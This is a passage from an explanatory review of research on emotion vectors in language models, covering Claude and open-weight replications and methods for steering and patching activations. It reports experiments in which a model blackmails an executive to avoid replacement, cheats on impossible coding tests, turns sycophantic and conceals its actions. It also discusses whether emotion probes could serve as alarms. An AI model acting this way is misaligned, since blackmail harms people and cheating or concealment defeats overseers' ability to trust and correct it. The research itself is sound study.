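To check the vectors, the team wrote 12 user messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's daughter has just taken her first steps. In another, someone is breaking into the user's home and the user's phone is almost dead. The team measured how closely the activation at the last token before the reply aligned with each vector, and the vector for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector was active on all 12 messages, which is consistent with a model about to reply sympathetically.

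Messages like these still contain telltale words, so another test changed only a number. In the test message, a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, with doses ranging from safe to dangerous. The reading on the "afraid" vector rose with the dose. The team also used a similar message to compare 1,000 mg with 8,000 mg layer by layer. Early layers showed no systematic difference at the number's position in the text, but in later layers the "terrified" reading was higher for the dangerous dose.

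The dose test is better evidence than the stories or the 12 messages. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story protocol with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Averaging these vectors over a story was enough to decode its emotion, even when the topic was new and the emotion word was banned. Anthropic's sample story for "desperate" is about a man facing arrest who has lost his job and whose wife has left him. The story never uses the word "desperate" but contains many words that often appear near it. It isn't obvious how an average of word vectors could represent that 8,000 mg is dangerous and 1,000 mg is not.

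The position of the reading also matters. Anthropic wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the reply's, such as one from a cheerful user who plans to drive all night without sleep. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings just before the reply (r = 0.11). Readings just before the reply also predicted the readings during it better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). In the refund shop, a high anger reading on the customer's letter would therefore show mainly that the letter is angry.

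The team also found two sets of emotion directions in dialogue, one for the speaker and one for the other person, and the two sets were nearly at right angles to each other. The vectors from stories resemble the speaker's set. The same directions appeared when the speakers were two unnamed people, so neither set is specific to the user or the assistant.

These readings follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the team found no convincing sign of a mood that the model carries from token to token. A classifier trained to detect a character's unexpressed emotion did well on held-out dialogues of the same kind, but in ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. If a message has a lasting effect on a long task, the model may be attending back to it each time.

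### Preferences

In the first causal test, Claude chose between two activities at a time, drawn from a set of 64. The team turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

The team then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors' activation at the words describing it. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activity's rating at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. To test whether the vectors also affect the model's choices, the team added each of 35 vectors at the words describing half of the activities, left the other half alone and reran the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities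 by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead is chosen about 77% of the time.

Across the 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's reading and the original ratings predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85). But the 35 results are not independent, because the emotion vectors differ most along one axis, from unpleasant to pleasant. If pushing the model along that axis changes its preferences, all 35 points will fall near a line, even if nothing specific to bliss or hostility matters. The steering was also strong, with an added vector half the typical length of an activation.

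### Blackmail and impossible code

The behavioural tests used much weaker pushes, at most a tenth of that length. In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The team used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test and never blackmailed anyone.

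In the reward hacking tasks, the model had to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. In one task, it had to sum a list of numbers faster than Python can. The numbers in every test list happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could cheat by using a formula that works only for such lists.

| Behaviour, with steering at strength 0.05 | No steering | Towards desperate | Away from desperate | Towards calm | Away from calm |
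|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, in one version of the scenario | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Reward hacking, in the list-summing task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Across all seven coding tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with the strongest steering away from desperation to about 70% with the strongest steering towards it. The fourteen-fold increase that Anthropic reports is between these two extremes, so the increase over the unsteered model is smaller. Steering with calm over the same range lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

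The effect on blackmail is too large to be sampling noise. The team ran each version of the prompt 50 times when comparing them. If the steering rates also come from 50 runs each, the 50-point rise under desperation has a 95% interval of about 33 to 67 points. The observed rates of zero are uncertain too, because a true rate of 6% could still produce no blackmail in 50 runs.

Steering with either the "happy" or the "sad" vector lowered the blackmail rate, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the emotion is pleasant. This also makes decreases in the rate harder to interpret than increases. To blackmail the executive, the model has to connect the affair with the decision to replace the assistant, then write a threat. Steering that disrupts this reasoning would lower the rate, whatever emotion the vector represents. Disruption is much less likely to explain a rise from 22% to 72%.

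Steering toward anger raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten and therefore didn't count as blackmail. Steering strongly away from calm often had the same result. A researcher who looked only at the blackmail rate would have mistaken the drop for better behavior.

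Pushing the model towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made it more sycophantic, and pushing it away from them made it harsher. When pushed towards "loving", it encouraged a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Pushing it away from "nervous" made it blackmail more often and express fewer moral doubts in its reasoning.

Steering with an emotion vector can change a model's decision without any sign of the emotion in its text, so the wording is an unreliable guide to whether steering has affected the decision. In the list-summing task, a model steered towards desperation wrote composed, technical reasoning and then cheated. Steering away from calm also produced cheating, along with outbursts in capital letters. In the blackmail scenario, however, steering towards desperation made the reasoning frantic.

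These results show that the vectors can control behavior, but not how much of a prompt's effect passes through them. The team wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt, and higher desperation readings before the reply tended to go with more blackmail, but this is a correlation across only six prompts. A test of mediation needs to set the reading under one prompt to its value under another, while the steering runs only add or subtract a fixed amount of desperation.

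### The arrangement of emotions in open models

Most replications have tested whether open models arrange emotions the same way Claude does. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). In Claude, the first principal component of the 171 vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Anthropic didn't find this surprising and expected even a simple model of word meanings to show something similar.

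*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found the valence axis in two open-weight models. The correlation reached 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These are the highest values across all layers and two sets of stories. Selecting the highest values biases the results upward, so they don't show that Gemma's axis is clearer than Claude's.

The best layers were at very different depths. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it peaked early, at layer 16 of 42, and collapsed soon after. With the stories Apertus wrote, a researcher who copied Anthropic's choice of a layer two-thirds of the way through would have found almost no valence on Gemma's first component. The overall arrangement of the vectors remained fairly stable, so Gemma probably still represented valence along another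 direction.

The results for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. The best correlations were 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with Gemma's stories, but 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's stories. Because Gemma's stories gave higher correlations in both models, a weak arousal axis may be due to the texts. Van der Ben and colleagues used only nine stories per emotion and did no steering.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original method much more closely. Hollowell used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 205,200 new stories and ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The first component correlated with valence at 0.72. The second correlated with arousal at 0.67, almost the same as in Claude, but this result depended on using late layers and all 171 emotions. In random subsets of 27 emotions, the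 median correlation with arousal was only 0.43. Hollowell therefore counts valence as replicated but not arousal.

Some of this structure is already present in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer adds context. The valence correlation there was 0.48, but the arousal correlation was only 0.18, so the layers contribute most of the arousal structure. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), found valence correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 in all six Gemma 2 models it tested, which varied in size and included models with and without instruction tuning.

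A familiar arrangement doesn't guarantee that the vectors detect emotions in new prompts. Hollowell tried 12 scenarios that imply an emotion, and the vector with the highest reading was wrong every time. One reason is that some vectors score higher than others on any text. Suppose "calm" averages 10 over all the scenarios and "afraid" averages 2. If the break-in scores 9 on "calm" and 5 on "afraid", then "calm" has the higher raw reading, even though it is 1 below its average and "afraid" is 3 above. When Hollowell subtracted each vector's average, the right emotion was among the top 15 for all 12 scenarios. But Hollowell chose this correction after the first test failed, and treats the result as a clue. The readings also came from the end of the user's message, which was the weaker position in Claude.

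### Twelve models and one set of passages

Jeong's comparison of twelve small models covers the most architectures, with a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of six families. The models have one to eight billion parameters. Jeong again listed how similar each pair of emotions was, this time for 21 emotions, and compared the lists between models. For the instruction-tuned models of five families, the rank correlations between lists were 0.74 to 0.92.

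However, all the models read the same passages, so part of this agreement could come from the passages themselves. The success of static word vectors makes this a serious possibility. The agreement also depends on using one extraction method throughout, since when Jeong varied the story-writing method, even vectors from the same model barely agreed.

Another confound appeared in the base version of Gemma-3 1B, the sixth family, where even unrelated neutral sentences produced activations that pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.997. This version's list of similarities had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the lists from all the other models, including its own instruction-tuned version. Jeong concludes that the measurement is unreliable, so the low correlation isn't good evidence that the model represents emotions very differently. Subtracting a constant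 from the list and dividing by its spread doesn't help, because neither step changes the ranks.

Jeong also compared two models that differ in how readily they give in to a user. When a user insisted on a wrong answer for five turns, Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave up its correct answer in eight of ten scenarios and Llama 3.2 3B in two. Their lists of similarities still correlated at 0.81. Jeong infers that the difference in behaviour arises in later processing that uses the shared representation. That is possible, but we can only tell from these lists which emotions lie near each other, not how strongly later layers respond to any of the vectors or whether emotion has anything to do with giving in to the user.

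### Llama's preferences move the wrong way

Junyuan Hong's *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (2026) is the most direct open-weight test of the preference result, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Hong generated another 205,200 stories and repeated both the readings and the steering.

The readings replicated well. The intended emotion scored highest in 9 of the 12 scenarios, and its average rank was 1.33. When Hong varied quantities such as the Tylenol dose, 19 of 24 trends went in the expected direction, compared with 12 expected by chance. The vectors also tracked the model's preferences. The "hostile" reading correlated with the Elo ratings at −0.71, close to the −0.74 in Claude.

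The steering result did not replicate. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between reading and steering effect was −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Adding pleasant emotions tended to make the steered activities less popular, and only 3 of the 35 effects had the expected sign. Hong counts the correlation as a success because its absolute value exceeded the criterion of 0.4, and describes it as evidence of a strong causal structure. But the original claim was about the direction of the effect, so a correlation with the wrong sign is a poor replication, however strong it is.

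The effects were also tiny. Adding the "content" vector lowered the steered activities' ratings by 4.6 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" raised them by 0.7. A drop of 4.6 points lowers an activity's chance of winning an even matchup from 50% to about 49.3%. The shift from "content" is about 46 times smaller than Claude's shift from "blissful". Hong points out that Llama's ratings cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, which leaves a factor of about 13 unexplained.

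According to Hong, the sign reversed because pleasant vectors raised Llama's preference for helpful activities but sharply lowered its preference for unsafe ones, so the average fell. If so, averaging over all the activities hides effects in both directions, and the safe and unsafe ones need separate scores. Hong attributes the pattern to Llama's safety training. However, a smaller pilot on the same model, with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, gave a correlation of +0.868 and the expected sign in all ten cases tested. The safety training was the same both times, so it can't explain the reversal by itself, and the change in method must also have mattered.

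Stating a preference between two activities is also a mild kind of decision. The evidence from open models on behaviour closer to Anthropic's main tests comes from a blackmail replication on Gemma 4 31B and a study of Qwen 3.5 on impossible coding problems.

### Steering the emotional tone of the text

It is easier to make a model sound angry than to show that anger changes its decisions. Before Anthropic's study appeared, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steered emotional expression in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (This is not the Wang who measured agreement with wrong opinions.) They wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and prompted the model to respond to each of the 480 events with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each event, they subtracted the mean activation across the six emotions from the activation for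 each emotion. They then averaged the results for each emotion across events to get its direction.

They then removed the emotional instruction and added a direction at the last token of the user's message, in ten middle layers. On new events, the model expressed the intended emotion 91.22% of the time, compared with 98.96% when the prompt asked for the emotion. In each layer, the added vector's length was 8 times the root mean square of the activation's entries. In a model with 3,072 entries per activation, that is 8/√3072, or about 14% of the activation's length, which is a large change, especially when made in ten layers at once.

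Wang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that produce these directions. They ranked neurons and attention heads by how much they contributed to the projection on an emotion's direction, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. Switching off two to four neurons per layer sharply reduced the projection, and switching off more, up to 128, reduced it only slightly further. Adjusting the selected parts directly, as a "circuit", produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of responses, slightly more often than prompting.

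These experiments show that researchers can control emotional wording in a small open model. The neuron test is narrower because it measured the projection, not the text. The emotional instruction was also in the prompt when Wang and colleagues recorded the activations, so the directions may partly represent that instruction. Most importantly, they didn't test whether the steered model makes different decisions. In the refund shop, a model steered towards anger might write a furious email and still refuse the refund.

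### Emotion or situation

Even where steering changes decisions, as it does in Claude, the name of the vector may be misleading. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the emotion vectors may stand in for something else, the model's representation of the situation it is in. The argument has four premises:

1. Each vector comes from stories about a human emotion. The method will find any direction that goes with those stories, whether it represents the emotion or the circumstances that usually cause it.
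2. The model may represent situations along dimensions of their own, such as how tight the constraints are, how many actions are available, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences are reversible.
3. People describe situations in emotional language, so the two kinds of direction overlap. An emotion vector will therefore respond to the situation, and steering with it will change the representation of the situation as well.
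4. Some of what drives behaviour may lie at right angles to all 171 vectors, where emotion probes can't detect it.

If the premises hold, most of the published results fit both accounts. The vectors would respond to emotional texts, have a valence axis and change behaviour when added, even if the model's decisions depended only on the situation. In that case, someone who monitors a model for desperation could miss dangerous behaviour that has no emotional signature.

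A toy example shows how steering could mislead. Suppose the first coordinate of a model's activations represents "few options left" and the second represents everything else that desperate stories share. Suppose also that the "desperate" vector is (0.6, 0.8) and that cheating depends only on the first coordinate. Adding 10 units of the vector raises that coordinate by 6, so the model cheats more, even though cheating doesn't depend on desperation as such.

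Peiris's evidence comes from the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and behaviour) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later closed model. On failed tasks, the desperation reading rose while the model was stuck and fell once it found a shortcut. In one case, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model presented a wrong proof of something unprovable. Peiris thinks these changes are better explained by the model representing that it has found a way forward than by it representing an emotion.

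In another set of tests, vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common and vectors for unpleasant ones made them less common. A vector for perfectionism, a trait rather than an emotion, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris suggests that both make the model treat its situation as calling for care.

For episodes in which the model concealed its actions, the card reports sparse-autoencoder features, such as one for avoiding suspicion, but no emotion readings. Her main proposed test is therefore to run the emotion probes on those same episodes. If the concealment features are active but the emotion readings do not change, the emotion vectors miss something relevant to the behaviour. If the two rise and fall together, she would count that as support for the emotional account. She also proposes the reverse comparison on failed tasks, checking whether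 reward-hacking features become active before the desperation reading rises.

### How far the objection goes

The first premise is the strongest. The subtractions in Anthropic's method don't separate desperation from having no options, and the results with static word vectors show how much of an emotion's signature can come from ordinary associations. The fourth premise is plausible, but it conflicts less with the study than Peiris suggests. Anthropic says that emotion representations are not the only causes of blackmail and reward hacking, and doesn't claim that the 171 vectors cover everything that matters.

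Her main test would therefore show whether emotion probes miss some kinds of misconduct, which is useful to anyone who wants to use them as an alarm, but it wouldn't show whether desperation causes blackmail. The model could hide its actions without any emotional signature and still be more likely to blackmail someone when the desperation reading is high. Two sets of readings that rise together wouldn't favour the emotional account either, because she hypothesises that emotions and situations overlap.

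The comparison of timing has a similar problem. Peiris argues that if the hacking features become active before or together with desperation, desperation is only a correlate. But desperation could still be one of the causes, because a representation of the situation could come first and raise desperation, which could then make the model more likely to carry out the hack. Only an intervention can distinguish these possibilities.

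One of her arguments fails as stated. She says that if desperation drove reward hacking, adding it should make the model visibly desperate, so the composed transcripts count against Anthropic's claim. But that claim is about what the representation does, and a representation can change a choice without changing the tone of the text, just as a person can cheat out of desperation and still write a calm email. Anthropic's definition of a functional emotion mentions expression as well as behaviour, so the composed text is some evidence against a complete resemblance to human desperation, but not against the vector's effect on cheating.

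Later, Peiris writes that steering with desperation changed the tone of the output but left the behaviour the same. This contradicts both Anthropic's results and her own earlier description of them. Steering with desperation raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%, and the tone stayed the same in the example she discusses. Steering towards calm reduced cheating and blackmail, which removes the main support for her claim that calming a model may change only its style.

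She also says the emotional account is hard to falsify, because its defenders can match each behaviour to a different emotion. The situational account has the same problem, since she chose the descriptions "an agent with narrowing options" and "an agent with a clear path" after the results were known. Both accounts need to name a direction in advance and predict what happens when someone changes it.

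A researcher could extract a direction for "few options left" from stories in which characters stay equally composed whether they have many options or none. In the toy example, removing that direction from (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8). If adding the remainder still makes the model cheat, having few options can't be the whole explanation. If the remainder has no effect but the options direction alone makes the model cheat, that would strongly support Peiris's account of this behaviour. The options direction would have to come from separate texts, and the researcher would need to add each vector at the same strength.

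Her objection applies to the broken tool case. Qwen3.5-4B's desperation reading was lower after the kind message than after the technical notice, but the kind message both reassured the model and gave it permission to give up. The four-message experiment could help separate these effects if it also recorded the desperation reading just before the model's next attempt. If permission lowers the reading as much when worded coldly as when worded warmly, and warmth alone does not lower it, the vector is probably tracking the available options. Only an intervention can show whether that drop makes the model give up.

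## Interventions that test whether a direction carries the effect

After the kind message about the broken tool, Qwen3.5-4B scored higher on the resignation probe and gave up more often. To find out whether the change inside the model caused the change in behaviour, a researcher has to alter the activation while keeping the prompt the same. Some ways of doing this show only that a direction can change behaviour, not that the prompt changes behaviour through that direction.

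### Five ways to edit an activation

The table shows what each edit does to the toy activation h = (2, 1, 0), whose projection on the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 2. The formulas assume that v has length 1.

| Edit | Formula | Toy result | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with strength α = 3 | h + αv | (3.8, 3.4, 0) | 5 |
| Ablation to zero | h − (h · v)v | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 |
| Resetting to a reference value r = 3 | h + (r − h · v)v | (2.6, 1.8, 0) | 3 |
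| Capping with a floor τ = 3 | h + max(τ − h · v, 0)v | (2.6, 1.8, 0) | 3 |
| Patching from another run, where the activation is g = (1, 3, 5) | g | (1, 3, 5) | 3 |

Steering adds the same amount to every activation's projection onto the direction. Adding 3, for example, moves a projection of 2 to 5 and one of 6 to 9. Steering tests whether increasing the projection changes the model's behaviour.

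Ablation tests whether the behaviour survives without the direction. It sets the projection onto that direction to zero, which may not be a neutral value. Suppose letters to the refund shop have a projection of 12 when they are angry and 8 when they are calm. Ablation moves an angry letter by 12 units, three times the difference between angry and calm letters, to a value that neither kind produces. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this problem for a refusal direction and reports that ablation made one model write nonsense.

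Resetting avoids the problem because the researcher can replace an angry letter's value along the direction with the value from the calm version of the same letter or, more roughly, with the average over calm letters.

Capping resets only the projections that leave a chosen range. The table gives a rearranged version of the formula Lu and colleagues used on the Assistant Axis. Because the floor is the same for every prompt, capping can't replace a reset.

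Patching copies a whole activation from another run, so in the toy example it also copies the 5 in the third coordinate. Researchers can instead copy only the projection, which is the same as resetting with r = g · v and gives (2.6, 1.8, 0).

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested a sentiment direction in the small open model Pythia-1.4B. They computed the direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on positive and negative adjectives in template film reviews. They then swapped the activations' projections onto this direction between positive and negative reviews, a method they call directional activation patching. At the best layer, the swap flipped the model's preferred answer in 81.8% of template reviews but only 17.4% of real ones. The direction clearly affected the answer, but on real reviews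 most of the information about sentiment must have reached the answer in some other way.

### Why steering isn't enough

A steering experiment can push a direction much further than any prompt does. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show how much this can matter. They studied a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question is about a film, player, city or song the model doesn't know. Earlier researchers had steered with this feature to make the model decline to answer. When Che and Li repeated this with a push of about the published size, the share of questions without a substantive answer rose from 33% to 79%.

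They then set the feature, at the last token of the name only, to a value near the top of its natural range. The share rose by 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Raising the feature to the much higher value used in the published steering increased the share by 12 points. The published steering had a still larger effect, probably because it also covered the later tokens of the prompt. As a positive control, they set a refusal direction to a natural value. This raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect an effect when there is one.

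Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a similar gap with function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made Llama translate from English to Spanish even though the examples in its prompt had been scrambled. It was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on scrambled and correct examples. A vector for the past tense in Qwen was 77 times as long as the corresponding difference. Shih and colleagues compared the vectors' effects with the effect of patching in the correct activations at every remaining layer. The full-size vectors achieved 82% and 54% of that effect, but less than 2% when shrunk to the length of the typical difference.

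Copying the entire correct activation at one layer also achieved less than 2%, even though that activation contains every direction at its natural value. So the information the model needs isn't all at the final prompt token in that layer, and a small edit there at natural strength could fail even if the direction is important elsewhere.

An average effect of the right sign doesn't show that a direction has the same effect on every prompt. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering moved the average as intended, but 29% to 43% of individual test items moved the opposite way.

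Shih and colleagues also put an edit through a more demanding test, which it passed. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal value for a written state, without changing the text, and checked the model's next step. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after equally complex random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. This is strong evidence that the model computes with the edited value, because an edit that only pushed it towards one fixed answer would produce that answer whatever the move. However, the test requires a known rule for how the answer should change, and few prompt effects have one.

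### Sufficiency and necessity

To test whether a direction carries a prompt's effect, a researcher can compare four conditions. In an invented version of the broken-tool experiment, the model gives up on 10% of tasks without the kind message and 40% with it. The researcher has a direction for permission and records the projection of the model's activations onto it just before the model's next attempt. They do this for each task, with and without the message.

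The sufficiency test omits the message and sets the projection to the value the message would have produced on the same task. The model then gives up on 25% of tasks. The necessity test includes the message but holds the projection at its value without the message, and the model gives up on 20% of tasks.

| | Projection at its value without the message | Projection at its value with the message |
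|---|---|---|
| No message | 10% | 25% |
| Message | 20% | 40% |

The total prompt effect is 30 points, so the shares are

sufficiency share = (25 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 50%

necessity share = (40 − 20) / (40 − 10) = 67%

Setting only the direction reproduces half of the effect. Preventing the message from moving the direction removes two thirds of the effect. This second fraction, the necessity share, is the indirect effect from Mueller and colleagues' formula divided by the total effect.

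The two shares differ because the direction has a larger effect when the message is present. It adds 15 points without the message and 20 with it. The 30 points therefore consist of 15 from the direction alone, 10 from the rest of the message alone, and 5 that appear only when both are present. The sufficiency test measures the 15, while the necessity test measures the 15 and the 5 together. Perhaps the message also includes the information that the tool isn't responding, and permission to stop has more influence when that information is present.

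The sufficiency share can also be larger than the necessity share. If the model gave up on 35% of tasks in both edited conditions, the sufficiency share would be 83% and the necessity share only 17%. Two redundant routes would produce this pattern, because either one can produce most of the effect when the other is blocked.

A modest gap between the shares needs cautious interpretation. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the standard error of the 5-point interaction would be about 8 points, and a 95% interval would exclude zero only with more than 1,000 runs per condition. The size of the gap also depends on the scale. Converting the four percentages to log odds before subtracting changes the sufficiency share from 67% to 61% and the necessity share from 50% to 55%. The original gap may therefore reflect only the choice of scale.

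Some gaps are far too large for this. Che and Li ran both tests, which they call installation and removal, on directions that separate known from unknown names in two models. The behaviour was again declining to answer. Llama 3.1 8B declined 44.75 points more often for unknown names than for known ones, and Gemma declined 27.7 points more often.

| Direction | Sufficiency share | Necessity share |
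|---|---|---|
| Known or unknown name, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Known or unknown name, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Singular or plural subject, Pythia-70M (147 features at six sites) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In Llama, giving a known name the projection of an unknown one made the model decline almost as often as it does for unknown names. But removing that shift in projection from unknown names had hardly any effect. A researcher who ran only the sufficiency test or only the necessity test would have either concluded that the direction explains the behaviour or dismissed it. Removing the shift probably had little effect because other tokens or later layers can carry the same information. In Gemma, the direction seems to have its effect only in combination with something else that unknown names produce.

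The grammar features show that both shares can be high. They also cover six sites in a very small model, so part of the difference may come from how much of the computation the researchers edited. Results for the refusal direction support this explanation. Setting its projection to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. A low necessity share at one site is therefore weak evidence that a direction is unimportant.

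Che and Li add a third test that can help with redundancy. They make an edit in an early layer that changes both the direction and the behaviour, then restore only the direction in a later layer and measure how much of the behaviour returns. This brought back 26% of the behaviour in Llama and 9% in Gemma. The Llama result is the strongest evidence that the model uses this direction at this token, and even there the direction accounts for only about a quarter of the effect.

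All of these edits may create activations that no real prompt produces. The sufficiency test, for example, combines the prompted value of one direction with an otherwise unprompted activation. Using natural values makes this less of a problem than in ordinary steering but doesn't eliminate it. Researchers also need to compare the result with that of an equally large edit along a random direction.

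### Swapping one word in a role prompt

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used patching to find where a role prompt has its effect. Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The system prompts had the form "You are a good student", with 16 possible words in place of "good", including "bad", "Asian" and "White". Each word was a single token, so any two prompts lined up position by position, and the researchers could copy an activation from any position without deciding which words correspond.

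The model answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU under each role. For ten pairs of roles, Poonia and Jain selected the questions that the model got right in one role and wrong in the other. They then reran the wrong answers and copied in the output of one layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) or attention heads from the run with the right answer. They measured the recovery by

Δ = (change in the correct answer's logit) − (average change in the logits of all four answers)

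If the correct answer's logit rises by 0.3 and the average rises by 0.1, Δ is 0.2.

The MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention heads in layers 9 to 11 had consistently large effects. Copying the first MLP's output at only the role word's position worked nearly as well as copying it at every position. The early MLPs had no direct effect on the answer, so their contribution had to pass through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs turn the role word into a richer representation, which attention heads in the middle layers then use to influence the answer.

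That account fits the results, although the result for the first MLP is less informative than it looks. At that point in the network, the two runs differ almost only at the role word, so copying the MLP's output there is close to changing the word. The result for the middle attention layers is more informative, since by then the information could have been anywhere. The larger Llama model gave similar results, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B also had large effects in its 18th MLP and first attention layer.

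The prompt effect was also tiny, with the negative roles lowering the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.0027 relative to the positive ones. Switching the role from "bad student" to "good student" corrected 272 wrong answers but made 245 right ones wrong. On most of these questions, two answers were probably so nearly tied that almost any change could change which one the model chose. If so, the patching results describe how a single word affects close decisions, and may not apply to roles that change behaviour substantially.

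Poonia and Jain copied whole layer outputs, so they found where the role has its effect but not whether a direction, such as one for competence or diligence, carries it.

### A persona that one vector can't replace

In *As X, Do Y* (2026), Xu looked at longer roles, and tested whether the effects of a persona and a task simply add up. The study uses four prompts for each combination. B stands for a neutral baseline ("a thoughtful person", or a request for general advice), X for the persona and Y for the task. For the activations h at a given layer and position, the persona and task effects are

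Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB

Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB

and the prediction for the full prompt is h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y. In a toy case with h_BB = (1, 1), h_XB = (3, 1) and h_BY = (1, 4), the persona adds (2, 0), the task adds (0, 3), and the prediction is (3, 4).

Xu replaced the real activation at the last token of the full prompt with this prediction, and measured how far the probabilities for the next ten tokens moved using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. In Gemma 2 2B, with short personas such as Yoda and Karl Marx, the median divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. The prediction was therefore a very good substitute in the early and middle layers and a poor one later. The same was true at the first two tokens of the answer, and in two small Qwen models.

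If the persona's effect is a vector that adds to the task, inserting that vector should be able to replace the persona in the prompt. Xu tried this with eight detailed personas, such as a doctor with 25 years of experience. Without an insertion, the median divergence from the answer with the persona was 3.05. Inserting the predicted activation at layer 14 lowered it only to 2.84. Even the true activation from the persona run lowered it only to 2.64, so errors in predicting the activation by addition can't be the main problem. Inserting the prediction at up to nine layers didn't help, with medians between 2.81 and 3.04.

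This happens because the model can also get information about the persona from positions before the last prompt token. When it processes the words "a primary-care physician", it computes an activation at each of those positions in every layer and stores a key and value derived from it. Each new token of the answer can attend to these keys and values. An edit at the last prompt token can't change them, because attention only passes information forward. If the persona text is missing, later tokens have no such keys and values to attend to, so the inserted vector has to supply all the persona information from a single position.

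The opposite edit failed for the same reason. Xu counted how many of 24 answers contained words typical of the persona, such as "symptoms" for the doctor.

| Condition | Answers with a persona word |
|---|---|
| Persona in the prompt, no edit | 16 of 24 |
| Predicted sum in place of the real activation | 14 of 24 |
| Persona effect subtracted at the last prompt token | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

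Subtracting Δ_X at one site made almost no difference, while deleting the persona text nearly eliminated the persona words. At that site, Δ_X failed both the sufficiency and necessity tests, even though the persona had a large effect on the answers.

This also weakens Xu's positive result. The answers kept their persona words equally well when the predicted sum replaced the real activation and when Xu subtracted the persona, so the count of persona words is weak evidence of how good the prediction is. A very low divergence at layer 6 may likewise mean that the activation there hardly matters, because later layers can read the persona again. The useful comparison would be the divergence after subtracting Δ_X at the same layer.

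For the kind message, an edit just before the next attempt may therefore be too narrow, because the model can still attend to "you can stop" at every later step. A fairer necessity test would hold the permission direction at its reference value at every token from the start of the message onwards, including the tokens the model generates. A run without the message can't provide reference values for the message's own tokens, but a neutral message of the same length or an average over many neutral texts can.

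### Layers and tokens

How many layers to edit depends on whether later layers can rebuild what an edit removes. To prevent such rebuilding, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and removed it at all 80 layers. Derails, the paper's term for an unusual type of response, fell from 21 to 9 of 50 completions in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Lu and colleagues capped narrower ranges (layers 46 to 53 in Qwen and 56 to 71 in Llama) and computed a separate axis for every layer. Using separate axes is sensible because a direction from one layer may not represent the same thing in another.

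Steering at several layers can accumulate because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Adding 2v at each of eight layers can total 16v by the end, whereas resetting the projection to 3 at each of those layers leaves it at 3.

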